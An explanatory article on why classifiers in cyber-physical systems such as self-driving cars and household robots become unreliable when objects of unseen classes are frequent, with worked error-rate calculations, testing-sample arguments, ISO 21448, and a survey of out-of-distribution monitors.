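# Reliability of classifiers in cyber-physical systems when inputs from unseen classes are frequent

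## How a classifier works inside a physical system, and what an unseen class does to it

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which engineers train on many examples labeled with their class and then use to classify new inputs. Some classifiers sort e-mail or medical scans. Others are part of cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software reads sensors and acts on the physical world, such as cars, drones, household robots and sorting lines. In these machines a wrong label has a physical effect, because a brake or a motor acts on it.

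Unless a classifier has been built to answer "none of these", it assigns every input to one of the classes it has learned. If a car's classifier has learned only cars, bicycles and pedestrians, it will give an electric scooter one of those three labels. If this happens every day, the car may be unreliable however well its classifier did in testing.

### From sensor to actuator

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. A perception component interprets the sensor data and passes the result to a controller, which applies an action to the physical machine, which engineers call the "plant". The action changes the machine's state, and the perception component must then observe the surroundings again. An error in perception can therefore affect later inputs. If a car fails to brake,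 for example, its next images come from a different position than if it had braked.

Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving vehicles, publicly documents the steps from sensor data to vehicle motion. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply the data. Detectors, many of them neural networks, find the objects and give each a class. A tracker estimates each object's speed, a prediction module estimates its path, and a planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed, which the steering and brakes carry out. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve possible labels: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, over-drivable, under-drivable and unknown. "Over-drivable" means that a vehicle can safely drive over the object. *ObjectClassification*, a message definition for ROS, the robot software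 framework on which Autoware runs, gives a leaf as an example.

The label changes what the vehicle does at several points. According to Autoware's *map based prediction*, if the scooter rider is waiting beside a crosswalk and the detector returns "pedestrian" or "bicycle", the prediction module treats the rider as intending to cross and draws a path over the crosswalk. The rule does not apply if the detector returns "motorcycle".

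In Autoware's *Obstacle Cruise Planner*, as documented in April 2025, the planner then uses an object's type, position and speed to decide whether the vehicle follows it, stops for it or slows down beside it. The planner calculates the following distance behind a moving vehicle from both vehicles' speeds, deducting the distance the vehicle in front needs to brake. For a pedestrian, it inserts a stopping point at a set margin. Developers can also set different passing speeds and margins for pedestrians, bicycles and cars. A separate module, described in Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects*, steers around stationary objects, but only those whose class is on a list the user chooses. The worst classification error is probably labelling a solid object "over-drivable".

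Autoware can detect some obstacles without classifying them. One of its functions finds objects by grouping lidar points into clusters, and another picks out the points that the vehicle must avoid or stop for. The newer stopping module in ROS's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* also applies a separate sideways margin to objects labelled "unknown". An object of an unfamiliar kind may therefore still make the vehicle stop, but this protection depends on which data each module uses. The April 2025 planner used the list of recognised objects and not the lidar points, and its developers listed as a known limit that the vehicle cannot deal with an obstacle that object recognition has lost.

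Uncertainty about a label can also be lost before it reaches the planner. The message format can carry a probability with each label. But Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) observed that methods for forecasting other road users' movements typically used only the most likely class, even though perception models often return a probability for every class. Such a method treats an object with a 40% probability of being a pedestrian the same as one with a 98% probability, as long as pedestrian is the most likely class for both.

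### Unseen classes, changed conditions and ordinary mistakes

A classifier's known classes are those in its training data, and an unseen class is one that occurs only in operation. Developers usually report closed-set accuracy, the share of correct labels on a test set that contains only known classes. This test relies on the assumption that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the training data, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The assumption fails in an open world, where unseen classes can appear at any time.

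Researchers call any input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution", and the term covers two different situations. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a perception system trained to recognise cars by day. A bicycle would be a new category, which they call semantic shift. At night, the categories may be familiar but everything looks different, which they call covariate shift. A stop sign in fog is also a case of covariate shift. The survey *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) makes the same distinction.

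Let X be the input and Y its class. Yang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution P(X) while the set of classes stays the same. Semantic shift changes P(Y), and P(X) with it, because new kinds of object produce new kinds of image. The terminology is not settled. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022), which deals specifically with cyber-physical systems, uses "label shift" for handwritten digits missing from the training data and "label concept shift" for a vehicle of an unfamiliar size or type, where the class stays the same but its appearance changes. Whether a three-wheeled delivery van is an unseen class or an unusual-looking car depends on how finely the classes are divided.

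It is useful to separate errors by whether the classifier's list of labels contains a right answer. For the stop sign in fog it does, and a better camera or more foggy training images might help the classifier find it. Changed conditions can still be dangerous. Cai and Koutsoukos varied the rain in a driving simulator and found that it could distort the estimated distance to an obstacle enough to cause a collision. The list also contains the right answer when the network misclassifies a clear daytime picture of a known sign, and closed-set accuracy counts that error. For an object of an unseen class, every label on the list is wrong. Closed-set accuracy does not count these errors, so it could reach 100% without removing any of them.

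Training a classifier on fewer classes can even raise its measured accuracy. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, trained one network on all 43 classes of a German traffic-sign collection and another on only 22 of them. The first labelled 88% of its test images correctly and the second 95%. The second network's test left out the 21 signs missing from its training, and 22 signs are easier to tell apart than 43. The network trained on half the classes also scored higher on three of the study's four other image collections, and on the fourth the two tied at 99%.

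### Why every input receives a label

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score for each known class. A function called softmax turns these scores into percentages: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all,

p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n)),

where z(i) is the raw score of class i and n is the number of known classes.

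For example, a network that has learned three traffic signs, "stop", "yield" and "no entry", might give an image raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. Raising e to each score gives about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. Dividing each result by this sum gives rounded values of 97.6% for "stop", 1.8% for "yield" and 0.7% for "no entry". The classifier returns "stop" with a softmax score of 97.6%.

The denominator includes only the three signs, so their percentages must add up to 100%. If a red advertising board with white lettering appears in front of the camera, the network still calculates a score for each of the three signs, and one score is the highest. If the board looks enough like a stop sign, the scores may again be 6, 2 and 1, and the network will classify it as a stop sign with a probability of 97.6%. That probability assumes that the object is one of the three signs and carries no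 information about whether the assumption is true.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of 1, −3 and −4, each five lower than those above, give the same percentages even though the network's response was much weaker. Softmax therefore discards the strength of the response, which can help identify unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues found that these images tend to produce weaker internal responses than familiar ones, and several detection methods use this difference.

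Some unfamiliar objects get low scores. For example, raw scores of 1.2, 1 and 1 give the first label only 38%. An engineer can set a threshold below which the system treats the label as unreliable. This helps to the extent that objects of unseen classes score below it.

Unseen classes are also a problem for newer networks such as vision-language models. These models learn from vast numbers of images and texts on the internet, and the user supplies a list of class names at the time of use. The model picks the name that fits the image best, so it cannot correctly classify an object whose class is missing from the list, even if the training data included that class. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six of these classifiers on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They ran each picture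 through twice, once with all 1,000 names on the list and once with the right name removed, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. They then tried to use the model's confidence to separate the correct answers in the first round from the wrong answers in the second.

With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the surviving answers were correct, depending on the model. The reported counts imply that 38% to 44% would have been correct with no threshold. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the surviving answers correct kept at most 11% of the correct ones. The test is hard because more than half of the answers in the pool came from pictures whose correct name was missing from the list, and the 999 remaining names often include a close relative of the missing class, such as another breed of dog. But a machine in an unfamiliar place may well encounter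 close relatives of the things on its list.

Two obvious repairs did not work well either. Miller and colleagues found that simply adding names to the list made the models assign wrong names more often, although a list of every possible name would solve the problem in theory. A "none of these" entry also did not solve it. Most of the seven object detectors in the same study already had one, and at a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, at best about one detection in five was correct.

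### The problem when unseen classes are frequent

In a companion paper, *Active Monitoring of Neural Networks* (2021), Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger write that frequent inputs from unknown classes hurt the performance of a classifier that was accurate in training. They say the classifier "can no longer be reliable" as a component of a cyber-physical system, and that the typical remedy is to retrain it.

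Lukina and colleagues give the example of a robot assistant in a new home. Its classifier has learned to recognize a finite set of household objects well, and the robot chooses its next action from the classifier's labels with little human supervision. When the robot encounters objects of kinds that were not in the training data, it labels them as objects it was trained on. Nobody notices, and the errors accumulate. They add that severe damage becomes more likely as new classes become more frequent and more diverse. This is a premise, and they did not measure damage, but it is hard to dispute for a robot that acts on every label.

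How often unseen classes appear also affects which responses are practical. A robot can stop and wait for help each time it meets an unfamiliar object if this happens once a month, but at fifty times a day it would hardly move, and its owner would spend the day helping it.

Lukina and colleagues point out that a system that relies on retraining stays exposed until somebody has collected enough examples of the new class. Many designs also include a monitor, a second component that runs beside the classifier and raises an alarm when a prediction looks untrustworthy. Once the classifier has learned a new class, the monitor must stop raising alarms for it but still raise them for classes that remain unseen. Lukina and colleagues propose updating the classifier and monitor while the machine runs, with a person supplying the correct labels.

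Engineers have three main responses to an input that the classifier cannot handle. In fallback, the machine switches to simpler or more cautious behaviour that does not use the doubtful label, such as slowing down or stopping. In retraining, engineers gather labelled examples of the new class and train the classifier again with that class added to its list. In handover, the machine passes the decision or the controls to a person, on board or remote. Yang and colleagues propose handover for a self-driving car that detects an object absent from its training and cannot make a safe decision.

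## What average accuracy says about reliability in operation: the calculation

Closed-set accuracy is an average over a test set. The owner of a robot or a car needs a different average, taken over the inputs that the machine meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore measure reliability by the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input it receives:

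λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here x is an input, and I(x) equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 if it labels x correctly. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs in use. The integral adds up the probability of all inputs the classifier mislabels. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, equivalently interpret λ as the share of wrong labels in an endless series of independent inputs from the profile.

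By this definition, the same classifier can have different error rates on different mixes of inputs. Suppose a sorting robot mislabels one glass bottle in five and never mislabels a can. Its error rate is 10% on a test set with equal numbers of both, 2% on a line with nine cans for every bottle, and 18% on a line with nine bottles for every can.

Zhao and colleagues trained a network to classify points in a square, divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated the error rate in each. The plain average over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall into it raised the average to 0.49%, because the errors lay near the border between the classes, where inputs were also frequent. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the weighting instead lowered the average from 10.7% to 3.7%.

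### What a test set without unseen classes leaves out

Test accuracy is a valid estimate of 1 − λ if the test set is a random sample of the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues warn that test sets often aren't, because engineers collect balanced data so that the classifier will do well on every category.

An engineer can correct for that kind of mismatch. If the line carries nine cans for every bottle, the correct overall error rate is 0.9 times the rate for cans plus 0.1 times the rate for bottles. This correction does not work for a class with no examples in the test set, because there is no measured error rate for that class.

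The more elaborate method of Zhao and colleagues has a similar gap. Where a cell contains no labelled data, they treat the classifier's most frequent label there as the true one. This assumes that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. In a cell full of objects from an unseen class, all the classifier's labels are wrong, but the method would count most of them as right. They concede that the assumption is strong for regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label those regions, but someone would have to find the regions first.

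A classifier that always picks a known class misclassifies every input from an unseen class, so the only number missing from the calculation is how often such inputs occur.

### A worked example

Let a be the closed-set accuracy and u the share of inputs in use that belong to unseen classes. Assume that the classifier does as well on known classes in use as it did in the test. The probability of a correct label is then (1 − u)a, and the error rate is

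λ = 1 − (1 − u)a = (1 − u)(1 − a) + u.

With a = 0.99 and u = 0.05, accuracy in use is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. The error rate is 5.95%, about six times the 1% in the test. Out of 10,000 inputs, the classifier mislabels all 500 from unseen classes and 95 of the other 9,500, so unseen classes account for 84% of the errors.

If u is instead 0.001, accuracy in use is 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.98901, so the error rate is 1.10%. The 10,000 inputs then produce 10 errors from unseen classes and about 100 from known ones. An engineer with this machine should work on the errors from known classes first, unless those from unseen classes do much more damage.

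| Share of unseen-class inputs (u) | Error rate in use if a = 0.99 | Error rate in use if a = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 0.001 | 1.10% | 0.20% |
| 0.01 | 1.99% | 1.10% |
| 0.05 | 5.95% | 5.10% |

The error rate cannot fall below u, however accurate the classifier becomes on the classes it was trained on. Cutting the closed-set error by a factor of ten removes more than four-fifths of all errors when u is 0.001, but only about a seventh when u is 0.05.

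The two sources of error are equal when u is about 1 − a. Unseen classes can therefore be called frequent when their share of the inputs exceeds the closed-set error rate, because they then cause most of the errors. This threshold is roughly one input in a hundred for a classifier that is 99% accurate, and one in a thousand for one that is 99.9% accurate. At the same u, unseen classes account for a larger share of a more accurate classifier's errors.

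A manufacturer cannot give a single value of u on a data sheet, because u depends on where the machine operates as well as on the list of classes. The same household robot may encounter unseen classes once in a thousand objects in one home and once in twenty in another. The value of u also affects a monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are justified.

The assumption that a stays the same in use is optimistic. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) describes a classifier trained to predict from sensor readings whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply to the right. The training data covered only a small part of the possible readings. Accuracy was almost 100% on the training data but 66% on the test data, although the test data contained no new classes. The classifier remained highly confident in regions where it had no training examples. When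 conditions change as well as classes, (1 − u)a calculated with the laboratory value of a overstates the accuracy in use.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose an engineer wants to claim that the error rate is below some value p. Zhao and colleagues treat successive inputs as independent trials, like tosses of a coin. If the true error rate were p, the probability that n inputs in a row all receive correct labels would be (1 − p)^n. Once this probability is down to 0.05, a test without errors supports the claim with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

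n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To claim an error rate below one in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 inputs without an error. A single error during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000.

A classifier with 99% accuracy could not pass such a test, since it would make about 300 errors in 30,000 inputs. The 3/p rule is more useful for rarer events, such as a red light labelled green or a serious crash. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) recommends testing for three to ten times the expected interval between mishaps, and the lower end of that range is the 3/p rule. For a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, he calculates a billion miles of testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

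The claim applies only to the kind of input in the test. If all 30,000 inputs came from known classes, the engineer has shown that the error rate on known classes is below one in 10,000. If one input in a thousand comes from an unseen class during operation, the overall error rate could be as high as 11 in 10,000, which is 11 times the claimed limit.

The other condition is that the samples are independent, and video frames are not. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. If one object at a time is in view, each for two seconds, those frames show only 500 objects, 60 times each. A classifier that labels a parked van correctly in one frame will almost certainly do so in the next, because the van looks nearly the same. If the other 59 frames of each object add no information, the test has a sample size of 500 and supports only a claim of 3/500, or 0.6%,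 which is 60 times weaker than the claim that 30,000 independent frames would support.

Further frames of the same object usually add some information. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per object and r is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same object. With r = 0.5, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to 984 independent ones.

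Repetition also makes unseen classes a bigger problem than the frame-by-frame error rate suggests. A tracker can take a majority vote over the 60 frames, which corrects many occasional errors on known classes. The 1% of ordinary errors may therefore shrink considerably, although some errors on known classes persist from frame to frame. Voting doesn't reduce the 5% from unseen classes, because no frame has the right label.

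Test results also go out of date. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. Under a strict reading of the 3/p rule, a retrained classifier counts as a new one, so its count of error-free inputs restarts from zero.

### The chance that the next object is of a new class

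An engineer who has a log of objects that the machine has met, with the right class for each, can measure u directly as the share of objects whose class is not on the classifier's list. It is harder to know how many classes are still missing from the log itself. The statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate, now known as the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next observation is of a class never yet seen ≈ (number of classes seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

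Suppose a delivery robot has logged 10,000 encounters with objects, and 40 classes occur in the log exactly once. The estimated probability that the next object belongs to an unseen class is then 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If any one of the logged encounters had come last, it would have been the first of its class only if that class appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 encounters.

The estimate is the value of u that the engineer could expect after retraining the classifier on every class in the log. If the new classifier had a closed-set accuracy of 99%, its error rate in use would be about 1.4%. Like the 3/p rule, the estimate assumes independent observations, so the log must count encounters, not frames. If it counted frames, an object that passed the camera once would be counted 60 times, hardly any class would have a count of one, and the estimate would be near zero.

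In an example from Koopman's slides, a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and the benefit of a billion miles of testing depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the engineers see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the engineers see about 1% of them, and fixing these increases the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

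We can tell which world the vehicle is in from the Good-Turing estimate, but not from the total number of surprises, which is about 1,000 in both test programmes. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none will have occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only ones of their kind, so the estimated chance is about 99%.

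Real environments probably lie between these extremes, with some common classes and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose the second most common class is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on without end. The chance that the next observation belongs to a new class is then about 0.7% after 10,000 observations and 0.07% after a million. Each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as much data, and more if the tail is flatter.

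Whether driving has a tail this heavy is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, also treat a seemingly endless supply of improbable events as a critical bottleneck. In his more recent essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many rare cases to catch them all. This is an expert's interpretation of the industry's experience and is not based on a measured distribution.

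Many of his rare cases also don't involve an unseen class. For example, a stop sign on a fixed post and one on a pole held by a road worker consist of the same familiar objects, but a car should respond to them differently. Evidence of a long tail of surprises therefore doesn't show that the tail of classes is equally long.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that if the tail is heavy, driving a vehicle until something goes wrong and then fixing the problem may never make it acceptably safe. The vehicle would also need a monitor to detect surprises.

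### Weighting errors by the harm they do

The calculation so far counts every wrong label equally, but in a physical machine most wrong labels do no damage. A wrong label does damage only if it changes what the machine does and the changed action hurts somebody or breaks something. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, labelling a red traffic light green is a safety-critical error, while labelling a green light red affects only performance. Dong and colleagues therefore count only safety-related errors when they use λ in a safety argument.

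The formula for λ needs one more factor to take account of this:

expected harm per input = ∫ I(x) c(x) Op(x) dx,

where c(x) is the expected harm if the classifier mislabels x. It is the probability that the wrong label changes the action, times the probability that the changed action does harm, times the severity of that harm. If a car takes an electric scooter for a bicycle and would have passed both at the same speed and distance, c(x) is zero. If it takes a fallen concrete block for something it can drive over, c(x) is large.

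Such weights can change which errors matter most. If the earlier classifier, with a = 0.99 and u = 0.001, labels a million objects, it makes about 10,000 errors on known classes and 1,000 on unseen ones. Most errors on known classes might confuse similar objects, such as a car and a van, so that only one in 1,000 leads to a harmful action. Labels for objects from unseen classes might be further from the truth, so that one in 20 errors leads to a harmful action. Known classes would then cause 10 harmful actions and unseen classes 50, so unseen classes would account for five-sixths of the harmful actions but only 9% of the errors.

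These rates are invented, and the unseen classes in a home could just as easily be mostly harmless ornaments. Neither λ nor u determines which case applies, so an engineer has to estimate c(x) from the design of the whole machine or from experiments with it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe crashes to a lottery jackpot, which is in a sense the most important outcome but would probably not appear in the results of a million tickets.

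### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses this problem. It covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. One of its examples is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because it is missing from the specification. In another, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

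Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise the standard clause by clause. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer evaluates the risk explicitly and changes the design until the risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios cannot be evaluated one by one, so the developer must use statistical testing that represents the possible scenarios to show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". One method is to vary scenario parameters systematically or at random to search for new hazards.

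The standard's example targets use placeholders instead of numbers. An acceptance criterion might be one accident per X kilometres, and the matching test might be an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence requires a run about three times as long as the acceptable average interval between hazardous events, under conditions that match the operational profile.

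Before releasing vehicles, developers must also set up a process for monitoring them in the field, because new hazards may emerge and traffic may change. For highly automated vehicles, this can include recording every scenario in which the vehicle made an emergency response or ended in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it enters when it cannot complete a trip. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, conclude that only customers' vehicles can supply such records.

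Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that developers can reach high confidence before release. They were writing about the 2019 forerunner of the standard, but the difficulty is statistical, so a new edition does not remove it. If hazardous events have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than anyone can pay. In their example, a developer collects 100 million miles of road data and tests a vehicle over 10 million miles. For events that each occur once in 100 million miles on average, about 37% of the kinds will be missing from the road data and about 90% from the road test. Together, such events may still be common. Koopman and Wagner propose that developers release a vehicle when they have good reason to expect it to be safe, then reduce the remaining uncertainty by investigating near misses and other warning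 signs before crashes accumulate. Because this makes public roads part of the test, they insist on rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture as conditions.

### Can high overall reliability outweigh rare failures?

A defender of automated vehicles can accept all of this and reply that human drivers fail too, and that if a machine causes less harm overall, it should not matter that some of its failures involve objects it has never learned. Koopman and Wagner use the term "positive risk balance" to mean that the automated car is safer than a comparable human-driven one.

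The calculation supports this reply in some cases. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and the machine has one per 500 million miles from everything it was trained for and one per 200 million from unseen classes. The machine's combined rate is one per 143 million miles, which is better than the human rate even though unseen classes cause most of its fatal crashes. If unseen classes caused twice as many, the combined rate would be one per 83 million miles, which is worse than the human rate. A developer who had tested only known classes would report one per 500 million miles in both cases.

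So the objection holds when the total includes failures from unseen classes, at the frequency and severity they have in use. Closed-set accuracy does not support it, because it omits those failures. The objection is also much easier to defend when failures are rare. With u = 0.05, the classifier is wrong about at least one object in twenty, and the machine can be safe only if nearly all those errors are harmless or caught by another component.

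Some critics reject a purely net measure of harm even when the total is favourable. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a reduction in net harm only the starting point. Koopman and Widen add further conditions, including that the vehicle must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human. Unseen classes make such a shift in risk a practical concern. Suppose an automated fleet halves the injury rate for most road users but triples it for wheelchair users, because wheelchairs were missing from the training data. If wheelchair users suffered 1% of the injuries before, total injuries still fall by 47.5%. An engineer would have to calculate the harm separately for each group to find the problem.

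Even the total is hard to establish, because the 3/p rule applies to it too. A developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer than one per 100 million miles. Those miles must be driven on roads that match the intended use, with software that has not materially changed. Crash records from deployed fleets come closest to meeting these conditions, because those vehicles encountered unseen classes as often as they occurred on the roads.

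## Benchmark tests of monitors that detect unseen classes

Developers who cannot list every unseen class before release can still try to detect objects of those classes when they appear. Most monitors score how unfamiliar an input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 5% of inputs from known classes cause a false alarm. If they allow more false alarms, the monitor also detects more inputs from unseen classes.

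Monitors differ mainly in whether they use only the raw scores from the network's last layer or the values in earlier layers.

### Scores from the last layer

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the softmax score is below a threshold t:

alarm if max p(i) < t.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this rule as a baseline in 2016. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still counted it among the most competitive methods.

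The weakness of the softmax score is that it rises when a stronger response widens the gaps between the raw scores. If an unfamiliar object doubles the raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 from the earlier stop-sign example to 12, 4 and 2, the softmax score rises from 97.6% to 99.96%. The object need not look much like a stop sign, as long as it has a lot of whatever the network uses to tell stop signs from the other two signs. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned only cats and dogs, which may confidently misclassify an airplane that has some feature separating cats from dogs.

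The energy score of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the strength of the response, which softmax discards. In its basic form it is

E(x) = −ln(e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n)),

and the monitor raises an alarm when E(x) is high. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give an energy of −6.02. Raw scores of 1, −3 and −4 give −1.02, although the softmax score is 97.6% in both cases. The energy score can therefore detect unfamiliar objects that produce a weak response. It does not help with the doubled scores, whose energy of −12.0 makes the object look more familiar than a real stop sign.

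Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, instead add "unknown" to the list of labels. To set up their method, OpenMax, the developer averages the raw scores of the correctly classified training examples in each class. The developer then takes the examples furthest from that average and fits a Weibull distribution, a statistical model of extreme values, to their distances. For a new input, the fitted curve gives a probability w(i) that the input is too far from the average of class i to belong to it. OpenMax transfers that share of the class's raw score to the new label:

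z′(i) = z(i) × (1 − w(i)), and z′(unknown) = z(1)w(1) + … + z(n)w(n).

It then applies softmax to all n + 1 scores. The full method also makes smaller corrections to the lower-ranked classes.

Suppose the raw scores are again 6, 2 and 1, w is 0.9 for "stop", and OpenMax does not change the scores of the other two classes. The new scores are 0.6 for "stop", 2 for "yield", 1 for "no entry" and 5.4 for "unknown", which gives "unknown" a probability of 94.9%. If w is 0.1 instead, "stop" has a probability of 94.9%. OpenMax can also detect the doubled scores, because 12, 4 and 2 are far from the average scores of a stop sign, but it cannot detect an object whose raw scores are the same as a stop sign's.

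### Scores from the inner layers

Before the last layer, the network has turned the image into a long list of numbers called features, from which the last layer calculates the raw scores. A distance-based monitor raises an alarm when these features are far from those of the training examples. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which Li and colleagues write, apart from a minus sign, as

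d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ(c)) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ(c))ᵀ.

Here e(x) is the list of features, μ(c) is its average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. For example, if two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 3 in the first adds 9 to d(x), while a deviation of 10 in the second adds only 1. Other monitors measure the distance to the nearest training examples, which avoids any assumption about how the features of a class are distributed.

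The box abstraction of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020), in *Outside the Box*, replaces the distance with a simpler test. The developer runs the training examples of a class through the network and records the lowest value l(j) and the highest value h(j) of each neuron j in a chosen layer. These limits form a box with one side per neuron. When the classifier later assigns an input to that class, the monitor checks whether

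l(j) ≤ v(j) ≤ h(j) for every neuron j,

where v(j) is the neuron's value for the new input. If any value is outside its limits, the monitor raises an alarm. For example, if two neurons ranged from 2 to 5 and from 0 to 1 on training images of stop signs, an input with the values 4 and 3 is outside the box.

The test needs only two comparisons per neuron, so it runs fast. But a box can contain a lot of empty space. If the training examples lie along a diagonal, the box also covers the two empty corners, and the monitor misses any object of an unseen class that falls there. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the problem by grouping the examples of each class into clusters and putting a smaller box around each cluster. In later work they replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance that the monitor can adjust as the classifier learns new classes.

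### Confidence far from the training data

The mathematics of many common networks makes their confidence rise on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the raw scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant, Vx + a.

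Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region the gap between the raw scores of classes k and j is

α(V(k) − V(j))x + a(k) − a(j),

where V(k) is the row of V for class k. The gap grows in proportion to α, and the softmax score depends only on the gaps, so it approaches 100%. The theorem says that for almost every x, and for any ε above zero, some α gives one class a softmax score of at least 1 − ε. Its condition is that no region has two identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network will almost always satisfy.

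A threshold on the softmax score therefore cannot catch all such inputs, even if the raw scores are rescaled first. The energy score catches some of them. If every raw score falls as α grows, the energy rises and can trigger an alarm, but if the top raw score rises, the energy falls and the input looks extremely familiar.

The theorem does not directly apply to camera images because, as Hein and colleagues point out, pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be multiplied by an unlimited α. They were still able to construct noise images with high softmax scores. To lower these scores, they trained networks to spread probability evenly over the classes on noise images, including the versions of each image that produced the highest confidence. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

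### What a conformal p-value guarantees

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold. Conformal prediction provides one by comparing each new input with a calibration set, a collection of known-class examples that the developer kept out of training. Any measure of unfamiliarity will do. The p-value of a new input is the share of calibration examples that are at least as unfamiliar:

p(x) = (number of calibration examples with a score ≥ the score of x) / (number of calibration examples).

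If 12 of 1,000 calibration examples score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 0.012. A monitor that raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05 would raise one here.

The false alarm rate of this monitor is at most about 5%, whatever score it uses, because a new known-class input is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration examples. It therefore lands among the most unfamiliar 5% about one time in twenty. (The exact guarantee requires adding one to both numbers in the fraction.) The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning the new input and the calibration examples would be equally probable in any order. Fog can break this assumption by making every new image more unfamiliar than the calibration images. Consecutive video frames also break it.

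The p-value guarantees a false alarm rate on known classes, but not a detection rate on unseen classes, which depends on whether the score separates the two. For example, if the guaranteed false alarm rate is 5%, a monitor that ignores the image and uses a random number as its score meets the guarantee but detects only 5% of the inputs from unseen classes.

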